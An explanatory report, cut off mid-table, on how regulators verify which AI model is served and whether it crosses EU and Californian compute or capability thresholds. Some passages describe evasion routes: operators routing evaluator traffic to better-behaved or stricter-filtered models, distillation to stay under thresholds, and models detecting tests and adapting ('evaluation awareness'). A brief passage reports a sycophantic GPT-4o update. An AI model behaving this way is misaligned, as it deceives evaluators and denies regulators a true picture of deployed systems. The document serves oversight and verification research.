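# Verifying which AI models are deployed and whether they meet governance thresholds

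## What a verifier must establish about a deployed model

Verification in AI governance means checking whether a party that builds or runs AI systems follows the rules that apply to it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, describes the problem as demonstrating to one actor that another complies with agreed rules, ideally while both keep their most important secrets. Secrecy makes this hard for advanced AI because many rules apply only to models above a certain amount of training computation or level of tested ability, and the companies that own such models have strong commercial reasons not to hand them to an inspector.

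Suppose a developer has 20,000 AI chips, each capable of at most 10^15 operations per second, and runs them for 90 days. It declares a single model, M. A regulator would like to be able to trust that the model in use is M and that M falls below the threshold.

### Weights, compute, hashes and roles

A language model such as M is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on its weights, a very long list of numbers. During training, the developer runs text through the model in small pieces called tokens and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the text better. Inference is the use of the finished model. A customer sends a question, and the chips run it through the weights to produce an answer, without changing them. M has 10^11 active parameters (the weights used to process any one token), and the developer says it trained M on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens.

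Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six FLOP per active parameter per token, which gives an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP for M. If the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, M is 10% below it.

To estimate how much computation the chips could have done, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) multiplies peak speed by utilisation, active seconds and the number of chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that goes into useful model operations. At full speed, the 20,000 chips would deliver about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Real training runs commonly reach only about half the peak, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND. At half the peak, the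 chips would deliver 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train M more than eight times.

This report refers to three parties. The developer trained the model and makes claims about it. The operator runs the chips, and is often the developer but may be a cloud company that rents them to the developer. The verifier, which may be a regulator, an auditor or another state, checks the claims. Other work uses different terms. Baker and colleagues use "Prover" for either a company or a government answering for the companies on its territory, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the developer the "attester".

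A verifier can refer to M without seeing its weights by using a weight hash, a short string computed from the weights. The hash changes if any bit of the weights changes, and nobody can feasibly recover the weights from it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes binding signed claims about training to such a hash, so that the claims apply to exact bytes rather than to a file name that someone could reuse for a different file. But a hash doesn't show which file the chips have loaded. For that, the verifier needs a model attestation, which is checkable evidence that a particular computation used particular weights and code, such as a statement signed by the chip that ran it.

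### Identity, property and completeness

The regulator's sentence contains two claims on its face and a third in the word "the".

*Identity* is the claim that the served weights and configuration are those of M. Configuration is included because a product's behavior depends not only on the weights but also on the hidden instructions that precede every conversation, the filters on questions and answers, the tools the model can call, the sampling settings, and the routing software that decides which model answers which request. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a scheme for proving to customers what a provider ran, the provider commits to number formats, hidden prompts and a sampling rule as well as to weights. An identity claim applies only as of a particular date, because companies change their systems constantly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate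 audit finding may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

*Property* is the claim that M has the training compute or the capability that the developer declared. Training compute is a fact about how M was trained, while capability is what M can do under test, so verifying one does not verify the other. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that using more compute at inference can raise a model's effective capability far beyond what its training compute would suggest.

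*Completeness* is the claim that no other large model was trained or served, on these chips or any others. The regulator's sentence only implies this by referring to "the model in use", and a regulator who relies on that sentence assumes there is only one.

Any two of the claims can hold while the third fails:

- Identity fails if the developer serves M's weights but switches off a safety filter that was running when the evaluators tested the system. M's training compute is as declared and no second model exists, yet the evaluators' results describe a system that customers are not using.
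- Property fails if the developer trained M on 4.5 × 10^13 tokens, three times the declared number. Customers get M, bit for bit, and the chips did no other large job. M's true training compute is 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold and well within what the chips could deliver.
- Completeness fails if M is exactly what the developer says and customers get exactly M, but the same chips also trained a second model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which only the developer's own staff use.

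Evidence for one claim therefore cannot replace evidence for another. Even a perfect attestation that every customer's answer came from M would not have revealed the problem in the last two cases.

### The four subgoals in the RAND paper

Baker and colleagues approach verification as an arms control problem and reach a similar division. In a paper not yet formally peer-reviewed, they examine how one state could check that another follows rules on large-scale AI. They begin with confidential declarations, in which owners and users of large clusters of AI chips report what they own and what they ran. (According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief for policymakers, such self-reporting does not replace external oversight.) The verifier must then check that the declared uses comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, and each of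 these checks has two parts.

| Subgoal | In the worked example | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1.A: declared uses are accurate | The declared run really produced M, and M really produced the outputs | Identity, and the training-compute side of property |
| 1.B: declared uses comply | M's training compute is under the threshold, or M scores below a limit on a test | Property |
| 2.A: declared clusters have no undeclared uses | The 20,000 chips did no other large job | Completeness, for known chips |
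| 2.B: no clusters are undeclared | The developer has no hidden chips on which to do one | Completeness, for all other chips |

The concept of property fits the division between 1.A and 1.B only loosely. With a compute threshold, nearly all the difficulty is in 1.A, because once the verifier has confirmed the training run, 1.B only requires comparing two numbers. With a capability threshold, the difficulty shifts to 1.B, because the verifier may know exactly which weights it has and still lack a test that measures what they can do.

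The scheme comes from nuclear inspection, where the International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a state's declaration is correct and complete. Correctness became subgoal 1.A, and completeness became 2.A and 2.B. Baker and colleagues added 1.B because a party can also declare a violation truthfully and hope that nobody notices. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency's safeguards as a guide for AI.

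If all four subgoals hold, compliance follows logically. In practice a verifier will have only a degree of confidence in each, and a developer that wants to cheat will target the least protected one. Suppose a regime would catch a swapped model 99 times in 100 but a hidden cluster only once in ten. A developer that can choose its method will hide a cluster, so the regime would catch it roughly 10% of the time. Even that may overstate the protection, since small violations under several subgoals could add up to a large one. To allow for this, the paper suggests building a margin into each limit, for example by halving it.

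Some rules need only one of the four. A rule that a company must run the model it advertises, and not a cheaper one, needs only 1.A. A cap on how many chips a party may own needs only 2.B, since it applies whatever the chips do. The regulator in the example needs all four, because "no model above the threshold without safeguards" also applies to models that nobody has declared.

The subgoals are separate problems for engineers too. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) design a device that hashes all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that an auditor can later ask the operator to show that its declared work matches the record. They aim to address subgoals 1.A and 2.A, leave judging compliance (1.B) to others, and exclude hidden clusters (2.B) from their scope.

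Baker and colleagues' framework covers only "large-scale" work, meaning thousands of high-end chips over multiple months, and this is an important mismatch with the three claims. At half of peak speed, training M would occupy about 2,300 of the developer's chips for the full 90 days, which puts M near the bottom of that range. Removing a filter from M takes almost no compute, so the identity claim can become false through a change that chip accounting would not detect. Baker and colleagues also concede that an advanced model may not need large-scale deployment to be dangerous.

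### Why count compute

Training also uses electricity, data, algorithms, skilled people and sometimes water, and a verifier could in principle track any of these. Baker and colleagues compare them by how narrowly each resource serves large-scale AI and how much physical space it occupies. Electricity requires large, visible infrastructure, but it powers everything else as well, so tracing it would mean inspecting a great deal of activity unrelated to AI. An operator could also spread its chips across many sites to lower the density of power use that would reveal them. The algorithms behind leading models are fairly specialised, but, like datasets, they take up little physical space. High-end AI chips meet both criteria reasonably well, because they are made for a narrow range of work and fill buildings.

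The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that compute is measurable and that chips, unlike copied files, can be withheld. It also says that supply is concentrated, with one manufacturer, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

Even so, compute does not measure danger. In the *Summary* of its longer study of verification, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development, calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability. MIRI also notes that most chips used for inference can be used for training, so a count of chips does not show which they were used for. Chip counts also become less useful over time, because the same violation needs fewer chips as chips get faster and algorithms more efficient. For this reason, Baker and colleagues think that preventing a given level of capability indefinitely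 is probably not viable.

Completeness is also hard to establish in practice because the developer may not own the other chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers a customer who spreads work across several cloud providers at once, and concludes that auditing each provider's records would probably require the providers to share information.

### Why testing the public product is not enough

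Most third-party assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone, including a regulator, can test. Brundage and colleagues consider these sources valuable but insufficient. According to Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, even invited evaluators generally get only "black box" access, meaning they can query a model but cannot inspect its weights, algorithms or training data. Baker and colleagues give three reasons why checks on public products fall short.

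Such checks cannot cover models that the public does not use. A public launch brings customers, press coverage and, under most current rules, legal duties. By contrast, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that governments and the public generally lack visibility into what companies run for themselves, and the earlier *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls systems in internal use the least transparent to the research community. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an internal model that it had given roughly 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that the company had given no release date. Outsiders learned of that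 model because OpenAI chose to disclose it, and testing every OpenAI product on the market would not have revealed it.

A test result may also be unreliable because the operator or the model recognises the test. A dishonest operator could identify an evaluator by the wording of the prompts or the IP address they come from, and send those requests to a better-behaved model, though Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this may be hard to do reliably. Such a substitution would be a failure of identity, and a good attestation on every answer should expose it. The model itself may also recognise the test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that "evaluation awareness", the ability to tell a test from real use and adapt behaviour accordingly, increasingly affects evaluations for deception. Attestation doesn't help in this case, because the test result is a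 poor guide to M's behaviour elsewhere even when the weights and configuration are M's.

Behaviour is also weak evidence about training history. If a model gives dangerous help when asked, a verifier cannot tell from its answers whether someone later trained its safeguards away or the safeguards never worked. Baker and colleagues use this example, and the difference would matter to any regulator deciding whom to blame. Behaviour is weak evidence about training compute too. An unexpectedly high benchmark score might suggest that the developer trained M on more than 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, but better data or a better algorithm could produce the same score.

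## Compute and capability thresholds in law and company policy

Whether it matters that M was trained on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens or somewhat more depends on the legal thresholds. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", which classifies it as a model "with systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. The figure did not change in the summer 2026 amendments, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which reproduces the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026.

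California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher than the European one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a two-tier law that defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. M's declared total is just under the European threshold and less than a tenth of the Californian one. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

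The compute threshold affects which training runs a verifier has to look for. At half of peak speed, the example developer's 20,000 chips would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than 12 days, so a European regulator has to look for short runs on the whole fleet as well as longer runs on a small part of it. At the same speed, the chips would need about 116 days to reach California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so they could not complete a run above it within the 90 days.

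### What the European lines require

The Act also applies to smaller models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. This threshold is only indicative, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to transcribe speech is not general-purpose if it can do little else.

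M's compute is 90 times the lower threshold, so its developer (the "provider", in the Act's terms) must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, that documentation covers the architecture, training process, data, computational resources and energy consumed. A regulator can therefore ask for M's compute figure even though M is below the higher threshold of 10^25. Above that threshold, the provider must also evaluate the model, test it adversarially, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

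The developer would not have to keep this documentation if it released M under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and no charge for use, as long as M stayed out of the systemic-risk class. Anyone could then inspect the weights, but the regulator would lose the record of how much compute was used to train M.

It is harder to tell whether the Act covers the previous section's second model, which took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and which only the developer's staff use. The Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission counts a model as on the market if the developer uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the Union. The Act therefore probably applies if the staff use the model to run the service that customers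 buy, but may not if they use it only for research. The compute is the same either way, so a verifier would need to know what the staff do with the model as well as how the developer trained it.

### Counting the compute

Under the guidelines' general rule, a developer counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, from the first large training run to the last fine-tuning. A developer close to the threshold could gain a lot from a favourable reading of the details.

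| Activity | Counts towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible | Yes, including samples the developer throws away |
| Training earlier weights that the developer merged into the model or started from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
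| Training a parent model whose abilities the new model learns by distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during training | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments that only taught the staff something | No |
| Repeating calculations during training to save memory | No |

The exclusion for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, is the most open to abuse. A developer could use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent model, then pass much of its ability to a smaller one whose own compute total stays below the threshold. That total would include the compute used to generate private training data with the parent, but not the compute used to train the parent.

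The exclusions also make the legal total smaller than the amount of computation the chips performed. A verifier reading activity logs will see evaluations, failed experiments and repeated calculations along with the training that counts, and usually only the developer knows enough to separate them.

The European Commission describes two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

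Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the utilisation. If M's training used 2,315 chips for 90 days (7.776 × 10^6 seconds), each running at half its peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, the result is 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

The other starts from the model. It multiplies the number of passes made in training by the operations in each pass, and for many large language models this reduces to the rule of thumb already used for M:

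C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to calculate how the weights should change. For M this gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines state the formula for dense models, which use every parameter on every token. If M used only some of its parameters on each token, its total parameter count would overstate the compute, and the longer calculation would also use the active parameter count, as this estimate does.

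The hardware estimate is very sensitive to utilisation. With the same chips and 90 days, M would cross the threshold if utilisation were about 56% instead of 50%. The Commission had to guess utilisation in its worked examples. For one image model, it took 200,000 chip-hours from the published description, assumed 50% utilisation and arrived at about 10^23 FLOP. The other method doesn't require a utilisation figure, but it relies on an honest token count. A developer cannot reduce either total by training with less precise numbers, because the guidelines count operations equally at every precision.

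Developers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. For M, the true total could be anywhere between 6.3 × 10^24 and 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP, so an honest developer could report M as below the threshold when it is above it. The same is true of any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The margin is a sensible allowance for estimates made before training ends, but a verifier who measured 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could not conclude from the discrepancy alone that the developer had lied. The assumptions behind the estimate, which the developer must document, would be better evidence of that.

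### Notification and later training

A developer must estimate its total training compute before the large training run begins. If it expects to exceed 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. In the notification, the developer gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it arrived at the estimate. The early deadline is practical because companies allocate chips well ahead of a run of this size.

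If the estimate is below the threshold, the developer only has to keep monitoring its compute use for as long as the model exists. It does not have to report the estimate unless the Commission asks. Regulators therefore learn in advance about models above the threshold, but not about a model like M, where a small error in the estimate would change whether it meets the threshold.

Suppose the developer later trains M on a further 2 × 10^12 tokens, about 13% more data. That adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, so M now needs a notification. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the start of its large training run, including work after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The weights before and after the extra training have different hashes, but they legally count as one model with a single compute total.

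The result changes if a customer does the extra training. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For M, a third is 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5 × 10^12 tokens. A customer who adds 2 × 10^12 tokens would be well below that, so probably nobody would have to notify, even though the training and the weights are the same. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third and calls the criterion primarily forward-looking.

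If a customer does not know how much compute went into M and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace the threshold with a third of 10^23 FLOP for a model outside the systemic-risk class. This is 90 times lower than the threshold for a customer who knows M's figure, so M's developer can greatly change a customer's legal position by disclosing that figure. A customer who becomes a provider, however, has to document only the modification and the data used for it.

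### Thresholds based on capability

Exceeding the 10^25 threshold only creates a presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission expects the level of capability required to rise as models improve.

The presumption can be wrong about models on either side of the line. A developer above the line may argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it must prove this. The European Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them, and strongly advises developers to add details such as the model's architecture, parameter count, training techniques and likely tools. It will not accept the argument that filters or other mitigations make a capable model safe enough to be removed from the class. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the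 case. If the developer wins, it must notify the Commission again when the facts behind the decision change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, judged against criteria in an annex to the Act. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The extra duties begin when the developer learns of the decision. But if a developer crossed the threshold and failed to notify the Commission, the duties apply from the moment it crossed, and it may also face a fine. A designated developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

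Companies have also written capability thresholds into their own safety policies. OpenAI uses two levels, High for a model that could strengthen existing routes to severe harm and Critical for one that could open new routes. Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, which concerns help with known kinds of weapon, and CB-2, which concerns help with novel kinds. These thresholds depend on what a model can do, so a model below every statutory compute line could still reach one. But the company that sells the model also decides whether it has reached a threshold, and outsiders have no statutory figure to check that decision against.

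A verifier needs different evidence for compute and capability thresholds. For a compute threshold, the verifier needs training records, chip logs or some other check on the declared run. Anyone with M's weights can count the parameters, P in the formula, but the weights don't record D, the number of training tokens. The weight file of a model with 10^11 parameters is much the same whether the developer trained it on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens or three times as many.

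The weights are much more useful for checking a capability threshold, because a tester can run them. But the result depends on the test. M might fail a hacking task when asked once and pass it with better tools, more attempts or more time to reason. One success is good evidence that the ability exists, while a failure may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. M's measured capability can also rise without further training if someone gives it better tools, whereas its compute total stays fixed until someone trains it further.

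### Is compute a good trigger?

The strongest argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training it, based on how many chips it has set aside and for how long. This lets a regulator act early, whereas a capability threshold by itself takes effect only after the capability has appeared and someone has found it.

A compute threshold is also relatively easy to state in law. The European Commission considered it impossible to write a precise list of the abilities that make a model general-purpose. It chose training compute partly because this measure combines model size and the amount of data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) presents 10^25 as an initial threshold meant to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies.

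The Commission nonetheless calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, a German trade article, argues that an efficient model can develop more dangerous abilities than an inefficient one just over the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. Ranking models by training compute can therefore place a weaker model above a stronger one, even within one company, though this example does not show that either model fell on the wrong side of a legal threshold.

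The threshold also becomes a less reliable sign of capability over time. The Digital Magazin article cites an estimate by Austria's regulator that Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly four times the threshold. As training methods improve, models below 10^25 will be able to do what that model could, while models far above the threshold may no longer be among the most advanced. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when changes in algorithms or hardware make that necessary. But an amendment can come only after someone notices that the old figure no longer works, and raising the threshold to exempt models that have become ordinary would also exempt new, efficient models with advanced capabilities.

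On balance, the objections are stronger against using compute to measure danger than against using it to trigger further scrutiny. The European scheme uses compute mainly to decide which developers must notify the Commission and start testing, and it allows evidence of a model's capabilities to correct the result on either side of the threshold. The correction is weaker below the threshold, because the Commission or its scientific panel must first suspect that a model is capable enough to be covered. A developer above the threshold has to notify the Commission and then argue that its model should be exempt.

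A regulator could confirm that M used exactly 9 × 10^24 FLOP without knowing whether the compute threshold is a good one. Baker and colleagues point out that even perfect proof that a model used fewer than a given number of operations, or scored below a given mark on a risk test, would not show that the rule addresses the danger it was written for.

### What a regulator may demand

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The guidelines specify that the higher of the two applies. Developers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so whether M's developer has to comply yet can depend on M's release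 date.

The Commission can start by requesting information. Under its *Article 91* text, it may ask a provider for technical documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance, with fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. For M, it could ask for the token count, the chip records and the assumptions behind the 9 × 10^24 figure. In October 2026, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. The requests, sent in late August, did not imply that any company had broken the law.

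*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself on two grounds: to assess compliance when the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks from a model in the systemic-risk class. Only the first ground is available while M is below the threshold and the Commission has not designated it. A suspicion that M is unusually capable for its size does not obviously fit that ground, because being capable is not a breach. The Commission might therefore have to designate M on other evidence before it could investigate M's risks directly.

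The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request access to source code, weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state during an interaction. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

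This is far more than the black-box access that outside evaluators usually get, and few other governments have anything comparable. Schwab and colleagues surveyed twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as a single jurisdiction, and found that only the EU legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. The survey excluded the United States and China.

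The regulation's rules on evaluations cover access and the choice of experts, but they set no procedure for checking that the model under examination is the one customers use. The developer provides the access, so it knows which machine or account the evaluators will use, even if the logs are switched off. It could connect them to a version of M with stricter filters than the one customers get. Access to the hosting infrastructure might expose the substitution if the evaluators compared the weights running there with the weights they had tested. Neither Article 92 nor the rules on evaluations require the evaluators to make this comparison, the developer to register a hash of the weights, or anyone to provide evidence that the weights still match a month later.

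The powers are even weaker for checking completeness. Articles 91 and 92 cover "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and address its provider. The Commission could ask M's developer what else ran on the 20,000 chips if it needed the answer to assess compliance, and the developer would risk a fine for answering falsely. But these articles give the Commission no equivalent power over a cloud company that just rents out the chips, even though that company may hold the only independent record of how long they ran.

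## Whether published evaluations can be tied to the models being served

Most outsiders lack the Commission's power to inspect a model and the servers that host it. They have the developer's published safety report, which gives test results for a named model, and the developer's API, through which other software sends a model questions and receives answers. If M's developer published a report on "M" and sold access to "M", a reader would naturally assume the report described the product.

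### What a model name refers to

Some model names are aliases, which the developer points to whichever version is newest. Others are snapshots, which are supposed to refer permanently to one version.

The Chinese company DeepSeek served ten successive versions under the alias "deepseek-chat" between May 2024 and December 2025, according to its *Change Log* (2026). In April 2026 it moved the alias to an eleventh, V4-Flash, and announced that it would retire the name on 24 July. The newer name "deepseek-v4-flash" referred to three models in under five months, although it looks more specific. In April it referred to a preview. On 31 July DeepSeek replaced the preview with a model of the same size and architecture but with new post-training, the later training that shapes how a model answers. On 10 September it redirected the name to V4.1-Flash, which has a new architecture.

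DeepSeek announced all these changes, so customers could follow them in the log. But someone with only an undated answer from "deepseek-chat" cannot tell which model wrote it. An unchanged name can also hide a change in legal status. For example, customers could receive M's new weights under the old name after the extra training that takes M over 10^25 FLOP.

One name can even refer to two versions on the same day. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging impulsive decisions. The company began to reverse the update on 28 April (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Free users got the reversal first, and paying users were due to get it later on 29 April (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). For some hours, "GPT-4o" probably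 meant one model for free users and another for paying ones. ChatGPT's GPT-4o had received five major updates since its launch, Willison noted in a blog post about OpenAI's account (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). OpenAI also planned to rewrite the system prompts (OpenAI, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*), which would change the product again under the same name.

Snapshots avoid some of these problems. In 2025 Anthropic typically moved its aliases to new versions within a week of release, and it recommended in its *Models overview* that customers use specific versions in their products. But a snapshot fixes only part of the configuration. Anthropic states in its documentation that the weights behind a given name stay fixed, while the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally alter behaviour slightly. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini,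 2026), a study of how long audits of commercial models stay accurate, records that Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 with the same weights and a new safety filter.

Companies that host other developers' models add further differences. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note in *Silent Updates* that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. Hosts may also store a model's weights at lower precision, which can affect its answers. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4, but Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same model.

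### Referential stability

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, define what a name would need in order to support a safety claim. They treat a name as an identifier, i, that leads to some configuration, s, when a person uses it in circumstances c:

r(i; c) = s

Here r is the mechanism that connects identifiers to configurations, such as a provider's routing system. An identifier has *referential stability* over a context C if r connects it to the same configuration for every c in C. The context can be a period of time, a country, a group of users or a combination of these. The identifier is unstable if r connects it to materially different configurations within C.

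Whether a model name is stable therefore depends on which users and what period it is meant to cover. "GPT-4o" may have been stable for free users on 26 April 2025, but it was not stable for anyone over that whole week. Software developers already work with this distinction in the version-control system Git, where a branch name moves to newer code by design, while a commit hash always refers to the same code.

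A safety claim is *bound* if its identifier refers to the same system throughout the context in which people will rely on the claim, and if people can still use the identifier to reach that system. Otherwise the claim is *unbound*, though it may still be true. Suppose evaluators find that M refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons, and the developer then weakens a filter. The finding remains correct for the system the evaluators tested, but calling M no longer reaches that system. If another team later measures 90%, it cannot tell whether the first team made a mistake, used a different method or tested a different system.

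Regulators face the same difficulty after an incident. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's model Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States intervened. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

A published evaluation also can't be tied to a served model once the tested model is no longer available. Facchini audited four models in September 2025 and a year later could reach only one of them in the same way, because providers had retired two and a host had withdrawn another from the service used for the audit. OpenAI has scheduled the remaining model for shutdown in January 2027. None of the contracts Facchini examined guaranteed a stable model or advance notice of changes. Some providers' documentation states notice periods of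 up to six months, but in the two cases where Facchini could compare stated and actual notice, customers got three months instead of six.

### OpenAI's system_fingerprint field

Some providers return extra information with each answer that might identify the configuration more precisely than the model's name does. The most detailed example Ristea and Mavroudis found is OpenAI's system_fingerprint, a code that OpenAI says identifies the backend configuration behind a request. OpenAI has advised developers to treat a new code as a sign that the system has changed.

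Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, the two researchers collected 69,600 of these codes, 11,600 for each of six model names. Each measurement consisted of 100 identical requests, with a fixed random seed and the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. They used the same prompt, account and network address throughout, so that nothing on their side could explain a change in the code.

| Model name | Type | Different codes | Share of the most common code |
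|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | Alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | Dated snapshot | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4o | Alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Dated snapshot | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Dated snapshot | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | Dated snapshot | 77 | 14.8% |

Dated snapshots did not solve the problem. Even the most stable one returned 37 codes in two months, and its most common code appeared in fewer than a fifth of its answers.

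An outsider could have used the codes to work out which snapshot an alias probably pointed to, but not to check that the snapshot had stayed the same. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, which OpenAI's documentation said it pointed to at the time. The May and November 2024 snapshots shared no codes with any other name.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the field cannot serve as a stable reference for evaluations. Their data support this, but do not show that OpenAI changed the snapshots' weights or that the answers changed in ways that matter for safety. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code depends on, and a different type of server or a software update might change it with little effect on the model. The study counted codes but did not test whether configurations with different codes behaved differently, so it does not establish how many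 of the changes were "material" under the definition. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and omits it from its newer API.

Facchini tested behaviour directly for one of the same snapshots, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. In September 2025 and again a year later, the model received the same 5,400 requests to decide how much to invest in a startup, with the founder's name and university varied. Taken together, nine measured effects of the founder's background differed between the two dates (p = 0.005). For example, the advantage of an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. This is some evidence that the snapshot's behaviour changed, but not strong evidence, because no single effect passed the stricter statistical test and the 2025 answers came with no record of which model had produced them. Facchini also could not tell from the answers whether OpenAI had altered the weights or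 only the way it served them.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall's August 2026 preprint approaches the problem through what companies publish. It defines a "silent update" as a change that materially affects users' experience without corresponding public disclosure. It also introduces a scorecard for nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and seven hosts, including Amazon's Bedrock, Together AI and Replicate.

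The scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, retirement policies and safety evaluations, plus four for hosts only. One person answered them using public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and linked each score to a dated source. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for a counterexample before accepting the result. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores. This check reduces the risk of simple errors, but the co-author did not score the questions independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would have agreed.

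OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. The individual counts are more useful than the totals, because a company can earn points for retirement notices and machine-readable logs without making its evaluations easier to trace.

| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
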